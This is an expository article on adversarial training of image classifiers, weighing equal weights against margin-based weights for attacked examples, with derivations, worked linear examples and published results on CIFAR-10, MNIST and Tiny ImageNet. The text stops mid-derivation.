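# Equal or margin-based weights for adversarial examples in adversarial training

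## Adversarial training and the average it minimises

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier assigns an input, in this literature nearly always an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a simple linear model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% once an attack could shift each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Adversarial training attacks the training examples and fits the classifier to the attacked versions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective ways to train a robust network.

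Most versions of adversarial training minimise the average loss on the attacked examples, so every example has equal weight. Researchers disagree about whether the weights should be equal, because an example close to the border between two classes is far easier to attack than one deep inside its own class.

### The min-max objective

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the attacker, usually by capping the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so a value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8.

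Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an input, y for its true class and δ for the attacker's change to x. The subscript ∞ means that the cap applies to each coordinate of δ separately. The loss L grows as the classifier puts less probability on the true class. The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ.

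The expectation runs over the whole population of inputs, which nobody has. Training therefore substitutes an average over the n examples in the training set:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The factor 1/n gives every example's loss equal weight. It is used because, if the examples are independent draws from the population, the plain mean of their losses is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for any fixed θ. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) also multiplies each loss by a factor ω<sub>i</sub>. These factors are non-negative and average 1 over the training set, and setting them all to 1 restores the usual objective. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, object to the plain mean because it ignores how close each example lies to the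 boundary.

For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. Taking its sign discards the size, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the budget. PGD-20 is this attack with 20 steps. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. One round of training runs PGD on a batch of examples, averages the losses at the attacked inputs, and adjusts θ slightly to reduce that average.

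To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what this kind of gradient-based search can find, but other attacks might find higher losses. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while ordinary training took the same kind of network to 95.2% clean accuracy. The robust figure is now of only historical interest, but nearly all later work still starts from the min-max objective.

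### Distance and margin

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The decision boundary of a class is the set of inputs at which its score ties with that of its strongest rival. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the distance from an example to the boundary as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

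$$d(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the classifier errs on } x+\delta$$

If the classifier already errs on the clean input, no change is necessary and the distance is zero. An example withstands every attack within the budget exactly when its distance exceeds ε. Distance is therefore the quantity one would like to know, but finding it for a deep network is intractable in general. (Ding and colleagues call this distance the "margin". Much of the later work keeps that word for differences between scores, and so do the sections that follow.)

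The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The probability margin is the same difference taken after softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities summing to 1. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the probability margin to set weights and illustrates it with two classes. If the true class has probability 0.6 and the other class 0.4, the margin is 0.2. If both have probability 0.5, the margin is 0 and the point is on the decision boundary. If the true class has 0.4 and the other class 0.6, the margin is −0.2 and the prediction is wrong.

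Either margin can be computed in one pass through the network, which makes it a convenient substitute for distance to the decision boundary. Its sign reliably shows which side of the boundary an example is on, but its size is a less reliable measure of distance. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) warns that even very close to the boundary, simple functions of the gap between class probabilities may not match the true distance.

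### A linear example

We can work everything out by hand for a linear classifier. Its score is w·x + b, it predicts the sign of the score, and the true label y is +1 or −1. The product y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and it equals the logit margin if class −1 has a fixed logit of 0.

An attacker who may move each coordinate by at most ε does the most damage by moving every one of them the full ε in the harmful direction. Coordinate j then costs the margin ε|w<sub>j</sub>|, and the total cost is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. So a point is safe exactly when

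$$y(w\cdot x + b) > \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

and the distance of a correctly classified point is its margin divided by that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same penalty for logistic regression, where a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient is already the worst possible attack. They also explained why tiny changes suffice for images. The penalty grows with the number of coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them.

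Take w = (3, −1), b = −1 and ε = 0.1. The absolute weights sum to 4, so a point needs a margin above 0.4. All three points below belong to class +1, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−margin</sup>).

| Point | Logit margin | Probability margin | Distance | Logit margin under worst attack | Loss under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, (0.8, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
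| Near-boundary, (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Misclassified, (0.3, 0.2) | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.10 |

The attacker moves the near-boundary point to (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the prediction flips. The same attack leaves the safe point correctly classified, with a margin of 0.8.

Equal-weight training would minimise the mean of the last column, about 0.76, with a coefficient of one third on each loss. The magnitude of the logistic loss's slope at the attacked margin is 0.31 for the safe point, 0.55 for the near-boundary point and 0.67 for the misclassified one, so the plain average already gives more influence to points with lower attacked margins. The critics propose a further weighting factor.

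The example also shows that a point's margin can change while its distance to the boundary stays the same. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary and every distance to it unchanged, but raises the near-boundary point's logit margin from 0.2 to 2 and its probability margin from 0.10 to 0.76. The point now looks safe by its probabilities, but an attacker can still flip its classification with a change of 0.05.

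### Near-boundary, misclassified and hard examples

Two of the three points fail under attack, for different reasons. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two reasons by writing robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. In the table each is one third, so the robust error is two thirds.

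Near-boundary examples are correctly classified when clean but lie close to the decision boundary. The cutoff for "close" is a choice. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues count only examples that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual budget, or 0.8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is a much narrower band than all examples within ε of the boundary.

Adversarial training also perturbs examples that the classifier already gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) points out that, strictly speaking, these have no adversarial versions, since the usual definition starts from an input that the classifier gets right. In that study, an adversarially trained network misclassified 13% of the CIFAR-10 training set. When the researchers retrained the network with those examples left unperturbed, robust accuracy under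 PGD-20 dropped sharply. Leaving an equally large set of correctly classified examples unperturbed barely lowered it.

Hardness describes an example's history over training, whereas the other two labels describe its position at one moment. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank examples by their average adversarial loss across all epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images by this measure are ambiguous, and some have the wrong label. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, instead count how often the model gets an example wrong during training.

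The groups overlap, and much of the literature treats them as one. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* justifies its weights by closeness to the boundary, but it also gives large weights to misclassified examples, however far they lie on the wrong side. Both papers on hard examples equate hardness with closeness in their theory, which uses linear models. Lee and colleagues define the hard example as the one nearer the boundary, and Liu and colleagues reason that the smallest margin means the largest loss. Hardness and closeness match when every training point is on the correct side, but not for a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", which may stay far on the wrong side throughout training. Such a photograph is hard and misclassified without being near the boundary, so a result about hard examples does not automatically apply to near-boundary ones.

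### A rival objective, a stronger test and a complication

Much of the evidence on weighting concerns TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their identity. TRADES adds a penalty to the loss on the clean input, and a tuning parameter sets the balance between the two. The penalty measures how much the prediction under attack differs from the clean prediction, whereas standard adversarial training compares the prediction under attack with the label.

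Accuracy under PGD can overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes and two other kinds of attack, including Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly always lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

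Comparisons also depend on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the lowest test error gave plain PGD training about the same robust error as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, so a new method trained with early stopping can look better than an old one trained without it.

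### Four answers

The question is what coefficient each adversarial loss should have, and whether the coefficient is the right thing to change. One answer is to keep 1/n. Another is to give more weight to examples near the decision boundary, as *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zeng and colleagues, and MAIL, the method from the paper on probability margins, all do.

Others recommend nearly the opposite, giving near-boundary examples smaller perturbations or smaller weights. Ding and colleagues, for instance, perturb each correctly classified example only as far as its current distance to the boundary and leave misclassified ones unperturbed. In 2026, *Robust Alignment* still describes opinion on near-boundary examples as divided.

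The remaining approach is to change the loss instead of the weights. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, switch to a different loss function for examples with small logit margins because they argue that heavier weights do not enlarge those margins.

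## The case for equal weights

There are four arguments for keeping the coefficient 1/n on every adversarial loss. The plain average estimates the quantity that robustness tests measure. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, already puts more weight on low-margin examples. Extra weights add settings that have no agreed values. Finally, in large networks the effect of such weights may fade during training. This last claim is the most surprising and fits adversarial training least well.

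### What the plain average estimates

The proof that the plain mean is unbiased takes one line. For fixed parameters θ, let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on an example after the worst attack within the budget. The attack may be hard to compute, but ℓ is still just a function of x and y, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)\Big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_i,y_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

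Kimura and Hino (2024) give this proof for ordinary losses in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, and it applies unchanged when the loss includes an attack.

If we multiply each loss by a weight ω(x, y) that averages 1 over the population, the weighted mean is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on a different population, whose density at each point is ω times the real one. Statisticians use such weights when training and test data come from different populations. Kimura and Hino show that the right weight is then the ratio of the test density to the training density, which is 1 everywhere when the two populations are the same.

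If a tenth of all examples lie near the boundary and a trainer triples their weight, they carry 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or a quarter, of the total weight. The trainer is in effect preparing the classifier for a population in which a quarter of examples are near the boundary, although only a tenth of test examples will be. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) defines robust accuracy as an expectation over the data distribution, and a test set estimates it by counting each example once, however close it is to the boundary.

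Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. If losses vary equally in both groups, the weights in this example make it as noisy as a plain average over 80% of the data, or 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

This argument has two gaps. First, unbiasedness holds for a fixed θ, but training picks the θ that does best on these n examples, so the average loss at the end of training usually underestimates the expected loss. Robust overfitting is an extreme case of this. Second, the average estimates expected cross-entropy, whereas robust accuracy depends on the number of errors. An example whose true class has probability 0.001 has a cross-entropy of 6.9, about as much as ten examples at probability 0.5 combined. A classifier that cannot get everything right may therefore reach the lowest average loss without making the fewest errors, and well-chosen weights could in principle correct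 for that. Unbiasedness is a good reason to make 1/n the default, but it does not prove that 1/n gives the highest robust accuracy.

### The emphasis already in cross-entropy

In the linear example, the logistic loss already gave more influence to points with lower attacked margins. Cross-entropy does the same for any number of classes. Let z<sub>k</sub> be the logit of class k at the attacked input and p the softmax probability of the true class y. The cross-entropy loss is

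$$-\log p = -z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to the true logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y}=-1+\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}=-(1-p)$$

A gradient step therefore pushes the true logit up with strength 1 − p. An example at p = 0.4 pushes with strength 0.6 and one at p = 0.95 with strength 0.05, so the first pushes twelve times as hard even with equal weights. The table gives more values, along with the logit margin each probability implies for two classes.

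| p under attack | Logit margin (two classes) | Pull on the true logit, 1 − p | Relative to p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.60 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Once an example is comfortably classified, its pull on training shrinks by a factor of nearly e (about 2.7) with each further unit of logit margin, so the loss already weights examples steeply by margin. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* grants that the size of the loss reflects distance from the boundary in ordinary training, but argues that a "blocking effect" weakens this relationship when the training data are adversarial.

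The twelve-to-one ratio applies to the logit. The change to the parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects that logit, which differs between examples. The number of examples matters too. In a batch of 128 with eight examples at p = 0.4 and 120 at p = 0.95, the eight have a combined pull of 4.8 and the 120 a combined pull of 6, so the safe examples can still outweigh the vulnerable ones. The pull is strongest at the top of the table, on examples that the classifier gets badly wrong, which may be mislabelled images far from any boundary. Cross-entropy therefore favours examples with low margins, which are not necessarily close to the boundary. Equal-weight training does not treat all examples alike, as the complaint claims it does, but 1 − p may or may not be the best possible emphasis.

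### Settings without agreed values

Margin-based weighting requires choosing a function that turns closeness to the decision boundary into a weight, a slope for that function, and an epoch at which to start using the weights. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes the best function as "still an open question" and presents several designed by hand. In its main comparison, every weight stays at 1 for the first 30 of 100 epochs, because distance to the boundary is uninformative while the classifier is still poor.

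Work on related problems has not settled these choices either. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which reweights groups of examples in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, also recommends a delayed start, but from the second epoch or a little later. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) is about training a small robust network to imitate a larger one. In its experiments, small values of the weighting parameter improve clean accuracy with little downside, but values that are too large substantially reduce robust accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack.

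Extra settings also make comparisons harder to trust, because they give a method's designers more chances to find a combination that scores well by luck. Equal-weight training is sensitive to tuning too. When Rice and colleagues varied only the learning rates and the epoch at which the rate drops, its best robust test error on CIFAR-10 ranged from 46.0% to 51.0%. A two- or three-point lead for a weighted method is therefore weak evidence that the weighting helps, unless the baseline was tuned as much.

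This argument concerns the burden of proof. Giving every example a weight of 1 is also a choice, and it is not necessarily the best one just because there is no agreed alternative.

### Weights that fade during training

The fourth argument comes from research on importance weighting, which multiplies some examples' losses by larger factors than others'. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network, without any attacks, to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the classes at ratios from 256:1 in favour of one to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Throughout training, they recorded the fraction of images the network classified as dogs on the cat and dog test images, on the other eight classes and on random noise.

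The weights changed this fraction greatly early in training, but the effect later faded, and for most ratios the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is inflated because it comes from majority votes over nine starting points, which reduce noise, but the comparison still makes a large effect of the weights unlikely.

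The fading depends on the network's ability to classify every training example correctly. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the weights still made no meaningful difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. The fading is also slow, with the class fractions beginning to converge only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. The most heavily weighted versions of BERT, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to settle.

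L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, partly restored the effect of the weights. A residual network still showed this effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but not without it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on CIFAR-10, found the same contrast between L2 regularisation and dropout.

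Byrd and Lipton could explain the role of L2 regularisation but could only speculate about batch normalisation. They also noted that if the strength of the weighting depends on the L2 penalty, a trainer who wants a particular weighting has to find it by adjusting the penalty, even though the two have no obvious connection. *STaR-DRO* now recommends this kind of tuning and treats weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty, as part of the reweighting method.

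### Why the limit does not depend on the weights

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the theory. Once a classifier separates its training data, it can always lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its parameters, so under gradient descent their overall size r grows without limit. For a linear classifier, let m<sub>i</sub> be the margin of example i when the parameters are rescaled to length 1. For large r the loss on that example is close to e<sup>−r m<sub>i</sub></sup>, and a weight w<sub>i</sub> changes it to

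$$w_i\,e^{-r m_i}=e^{-r\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{r}\right)}$$

A weight thus has the same effect as subtracting (ln w<sub>i</sub>)/r from the margin. A weight of 256 subtracts 0.55 when r is 10, but only 0.0055 when r is 1,000. As r grows, the examples with the smallest margins also come to dominate the total loss, and training can keep lowering it only by raising the smallest margin. Whatever the weights, the boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training point is as far away as possible.

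Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. The copies lie at the same point as the original, so the maximum-margin boundary does not move. Removing examples can change which points are nearest to the boundary, which explains why Byrd and Lipton did change their network's predictions when they removed examples from one class.

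Xu and colleagues prove a similar result about the smallest margin for neural networks, under a vanishingly weak penalty on the parameters and some conditions on the network's form. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for another class of large networks, but adds that the weights may affect which solution training finds if several share the maximum margin.

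The fading of the weights' influence also depends on the loss, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. If the loss shrinks like 1/(r m<sub>i</sub>)<sup>α</sup>, with α a positive constant, the factor r<sup>−α</sup> is common to all examples and cancels out, so the weights keep their influence as r grows. In their experiments with imbalanced data, a weighted loss of this kind beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

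All of this concerns the limit of endless training. For t steps of gradient descent on a linear classifier, Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the current direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

Here γ* is the maximum margin and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The vector p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and that share is largest for examples with small margins. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the weights w are from p*. Weights that favour small margins make this term smaller, and in the paper's experiments on a small separable data set, such weights brought the classifier to the maximum-margin boundary faster. So although weights are irrelevant in the limit under this theory, it supports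 using margin-based weights for training of finite length. The bound shrinks only with log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

### A worked example

In a simple example, class −1 has one point at x = −1, class +1 has one at x = 1, and the model fits the score ax + b. The boundary is the point −b/a, and the maximum-margin boundary is 0. The positive example gets nine times the weight of the negative one, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Training starts from a = b = 0 and uses the loss e<sup>−margin</sup>, which behaves like the logistic loss when margins are large.

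The two margins are m<sub>+</sub> = a + b and m<sub>−</sub> = a − b. Under gradient descent with very small steps each one grows independently of the other:

$$\frac{dm_+}{dt}=1.8\,e^{-m_+},\qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt}=0.2\,e^{-m_-}$$

with t the number of steps times the step size. The solution is m<sub>+</sub> = ln(1 + 1.8t) and m<sub>−</sub> = ln(1 + 0.2t), which puts the boundary at −(m<sub>+</sub> − m<sub>−</sub>)/(m<sub>+</sub> + m<sub>−</sub>).

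| Training time t | Margin of positive example | Margin of negative example | Boundary, weights 9:1 | Boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 1.10 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.20 | 3.04 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 7.50 | 5.30 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.40 | 12.21 | −0.08 | 0 |

The heavier weight pushes the boundary away from the positive example. The gap between the margins settles at ln 9, or about 2.2, while the margins keep growing, so the boundary drifts back towards 0, but very slowly. Both examples are on the correct side from the first step, yet increasing the training time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves the displacement.

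Now add an attacker, who may move any point by up to 1.2, and a second pair of examples at −3 and 3. The attacker can move the positive example at 1 to −0.2 and the negative one at −1 to 0.2, so no boundary keeps both safe. If both positive examples have nine times the weight of the negative ones, the total loss is proportional to

$$\left(9e^{-b}+e^{b}\right)\left(e^{0.2a}+e^{-1.8a}\right)$$

This has its minimum at a = b = ln 3, which puts the boundary at −1. With equal weights the minimum is at a = ln 3 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0. Both solutions are finite, so the difference caused by the weights now remains however long training continues.

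### Does the fading occur in adversarial training?

The two cases differ in whether the training data remain separable under attack. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that for linear classifiers the adversarial loss has no finite minimum when the attack budget is below the maximum margin, measured as a distance, and a single finite minimum when the budget is above it. In the first case, with a suitable budget, gradient descent tends towards a maximum-margin solution. Li and colleagues studied only equal weights, but Xu and colleagues found that in ordinary training the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that a linear classifier cannot separate. Together the two results suggest that the effect of the weights fades when the budget is below the maximum margin and persists when it is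 above, as in the worked example.

Attacked training data stops being separable once the attacker's budget or the number of examples is large enough. For data from two Gaussian clusters, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derived a sharp threshold for the number of training examples per input dimension, below which a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the attacked data and above which almost certainly none can. The threshold falls as the attacker's budget rises.

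If a network did fit its attacked data, the fading might be faster than in ordinary training. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training with a well-chosen budget approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of roughly 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for training on clean data. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) finds that adversarial training needs only polynomially many steps to reach a large margin, while clean training may need exponentially many.

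Adversarial training often stops well before the network fits its attacked training images. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the networks in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* still made errors on theirs. Early stopping shortens training further. Rice and colleagues got their best robust accuracy shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100 of 200. Byrd and Lipton's weights, by contrast, kept some influence long after their network had fitted its data perfectly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weights can have a large effect early in training. They trained a small network, without attacks, on two digits with 100 images each and two with only 10 each. With equal weights, the network learned to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183, but with weights favouring the rare digits, it had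 made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

Adversarial training also usually uses residual networks with weight decay and batch normalisation, the two ingredients that restored the effect for Byrd and Lipton. Weight decay alone may not be enough. According to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), regularisation changes the final solution only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly. However, that analysis covers linear models and very wide networks that could fit their data without regularisation, and adversarial training often leaves errors on the training set anyway.

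Recent experiments also suggest that weights can have a lasting effect. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) aims at robustness to random perturbations rather than worst-case ones, and weights the sampled adversarial inputs so that extreme outliers count for less. Removing the weights lowered the main robustness score on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, from 67.1% to 64.0%. Adding similar weights to ordinary PGD training raised the score from 59.0% to 62.2%. These weights do not favour near-boundary examples, and the experiment did not track their effect from epoch to epoch, but they clearly changed the trained network.

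Fading is therefore a weak reason to keep equal weights in adversarial training as people practise it, but the absence of fading strengthens the argument from unbiasedness. If the effect of unequal weights faded, they would be pointless but harmless, because the classifier would end up in the same place with or without them. When the effect lasts, the weights move the classifier away from the lowest average robust loss on the training data, so anyone who adds them needs evidence that doing so raises robust accuracy on a test that counts every example equally.

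## The case from an attacker who chooses its targets

The argument from unbiasedness assumes that the attacker is equally likely to strike any input. Zeng and colleagues reject that assumption. An attacker who can tell how vulnerable each input is may concentrate on the ones that are easiest to flip, and a classifier that withstands attacks on half of all inputs may then fail against far more than half of the attacks it meets. They accept the plain average for ordinary training, where test inputs come from the same population as training inputs. In adversarial training, they object to it because it ignores distance to the boundary and assumes a uniform attack.

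The first objection depends on the second. If attacks are uniform, each example counts once toward robust accuracy, and closeness to the boundary alone is no reason to give an example more weight. The case for margin-based weights therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose its targets.

### The weight and the algorithm

Let D be the population of inputs and D′ the population the attacker targets. The defender wants a low expected loss on D′ but has training examples only from D. As in the previous section, the right weight is therefore the density ratio s = D′/D. The disagreement is about which population the average loss should describe.

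Nobody knows D′, so Zeng and colleagues assume a form for the ratio:

$$s(x',y)=e^{-\alpha\, m(x',y)}$$

Here m is the probability margin at the attacked input x′, and α sets how strongly the attacker favours weak targets. At α = 0 all weights are equal. Because the margin lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible weight is e<sup>2α</sup> times the smallest, or about 7 times at α = 1 and 55 times at α = 2. Misclassified examples get the largest weights, narrowly correct ones get moderate weights, and those correct by a wide margin get the smallest. The weight, which Zeng and colleagues call "learnable", is learned only in the sense that it changes as the network's margins change. It uses no data about real attacks, and the trainer picks α by hand.

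Cross-entropy already emphasizes examples whose true class has low probability, and the margin-based weight multiplies that emphasis. With two classes and α = 2, the gradient on the true logit is about 108 times as large for an example at probability 0.4 under attack as for one at 0.95, compared with 12 times under equal weights. For an example at 0.05, the ratio rises from 19 to about 700.

The training algorithm runs as follows:

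1. Take a small batch of examples and add a tiny amount of random noise to each input.
2. Run PGD on each input (10 steps on CIFAR-10), but use it to raise the weight times the cross-entropy, and recompute the weight at every step.
3. Update the network's parameters by gradient descent on the weighted losses at the final attacked inputs.

The weight thus enters both the attack and the update. Its role in the attack is easy to miss, because a constant factor would leave the sign of the gradient unchanged. But s depends on x′, so the gradient has two parts:

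$$\nabla_{x'}(s\,\ell)=s\,\big(\nabla_{x'}\ell-\alpha\,\ell\,\nabla_{x'}m\big)$$

The second part pushes the margin down directly. With two classes, both parts point the same way, so the attack does not change. With more classes, the second part steers the attack towards the strongest rival class. In Zeng and colleagues' algorithm as written, the gradient in step 3 also passes through the weight, so the method partly changes the loss as well as the weights.

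A true density ratio averages 1 over the population, but the algorithm does not rescale its weights to average 1. If every margin were 0.5 and α were 2, every weight would be 0.37, which has much the same effect as cutting the learning rate by nearly two thirds. A comparison with equal weights at the same learning rate therefore changes both the relative weights of the examples and the effective learning rate.

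### Three accuracies

Zeng and colleagues evaluate their networks in three ways. Uniform accuracy is the usual robust accuracy. For importance-sampled accuracy, the attack on each test input is still the ordinary one, but example i counts in proportion to its weight:

$$A=\sum_i \tilde s_i\,\mathbf 1[\text{example } i \text{ is still correct}],\qquad \tilde s_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

They read the normalised weight as the probability that the attacker picks example i. The third accuracy counts examples in the same way but also uses the weighted loss to construct the attack. The α in these tests can differ from the α used in training.

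In the linear example from the first section, only the safe point is still classified correctly under attack, so uniform accuracy is one third. The probability margins under attack are 0.38, −0.10 and −0.34. With α = 2, the safe point has 13% of the total weight, so importance-sampled accuracy is 13%.

The table gives results for TRADES with a test α of 2. The attacks are PGD-40 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits), PGD-20 with about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and PGD-10 with about 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

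| Data set | Training | Uniform (%) | Importance-sampled (%) | With weighted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TRADES | 95.59 | 52.15 | 51.52 |
| MNIST | TRADES, weighted | 95.20 | 66.71 | 65.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.38 | 19.78 | 17.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, weighted | 54.10 | 23.62 | 19.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 27.90 | 15.33 | 12.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES, weighted | 28.16 | 17.79 | 15.01 |

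On all three data sets, the weights raise both importance-sampled accuracies and barely change uniform accuracy, and this effect lasts to the end of training. The gain also grows with α. On CIFAR-10, training with α at 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives importance-sampled accuracies of 20.29%, 21.46%, 22.68% and 23.62%, while uniform accuracy stays within 0.2 points of 54%.

With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, the gain is smaller, from 11.66% to 13.19%. The main results list a training α of 2 for this network, but other tables in the paper by Zeng and colleagues list the same figures under an α of 0.1. At 0.1, no weight can be more than 1.22 times another, so this comparison may barely test weighting.

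### How a network can score better without fewer errors

The test uses the same family of weights as the training, so some advantage for the weighted networks is unsurprising. A more serious problem is that each network's test weights come from its own margins. Two networks therefore face different attackers, and the less confident network faces the milder one.

Suppose that 54% of test examples survive the attack, each with a margin of +c, and the other 46% fail with a margin of −c. Importance-sampled accuracy is then

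$$\frac{0.54}{0.54+0.46\,e^{2\alpha c}}$$

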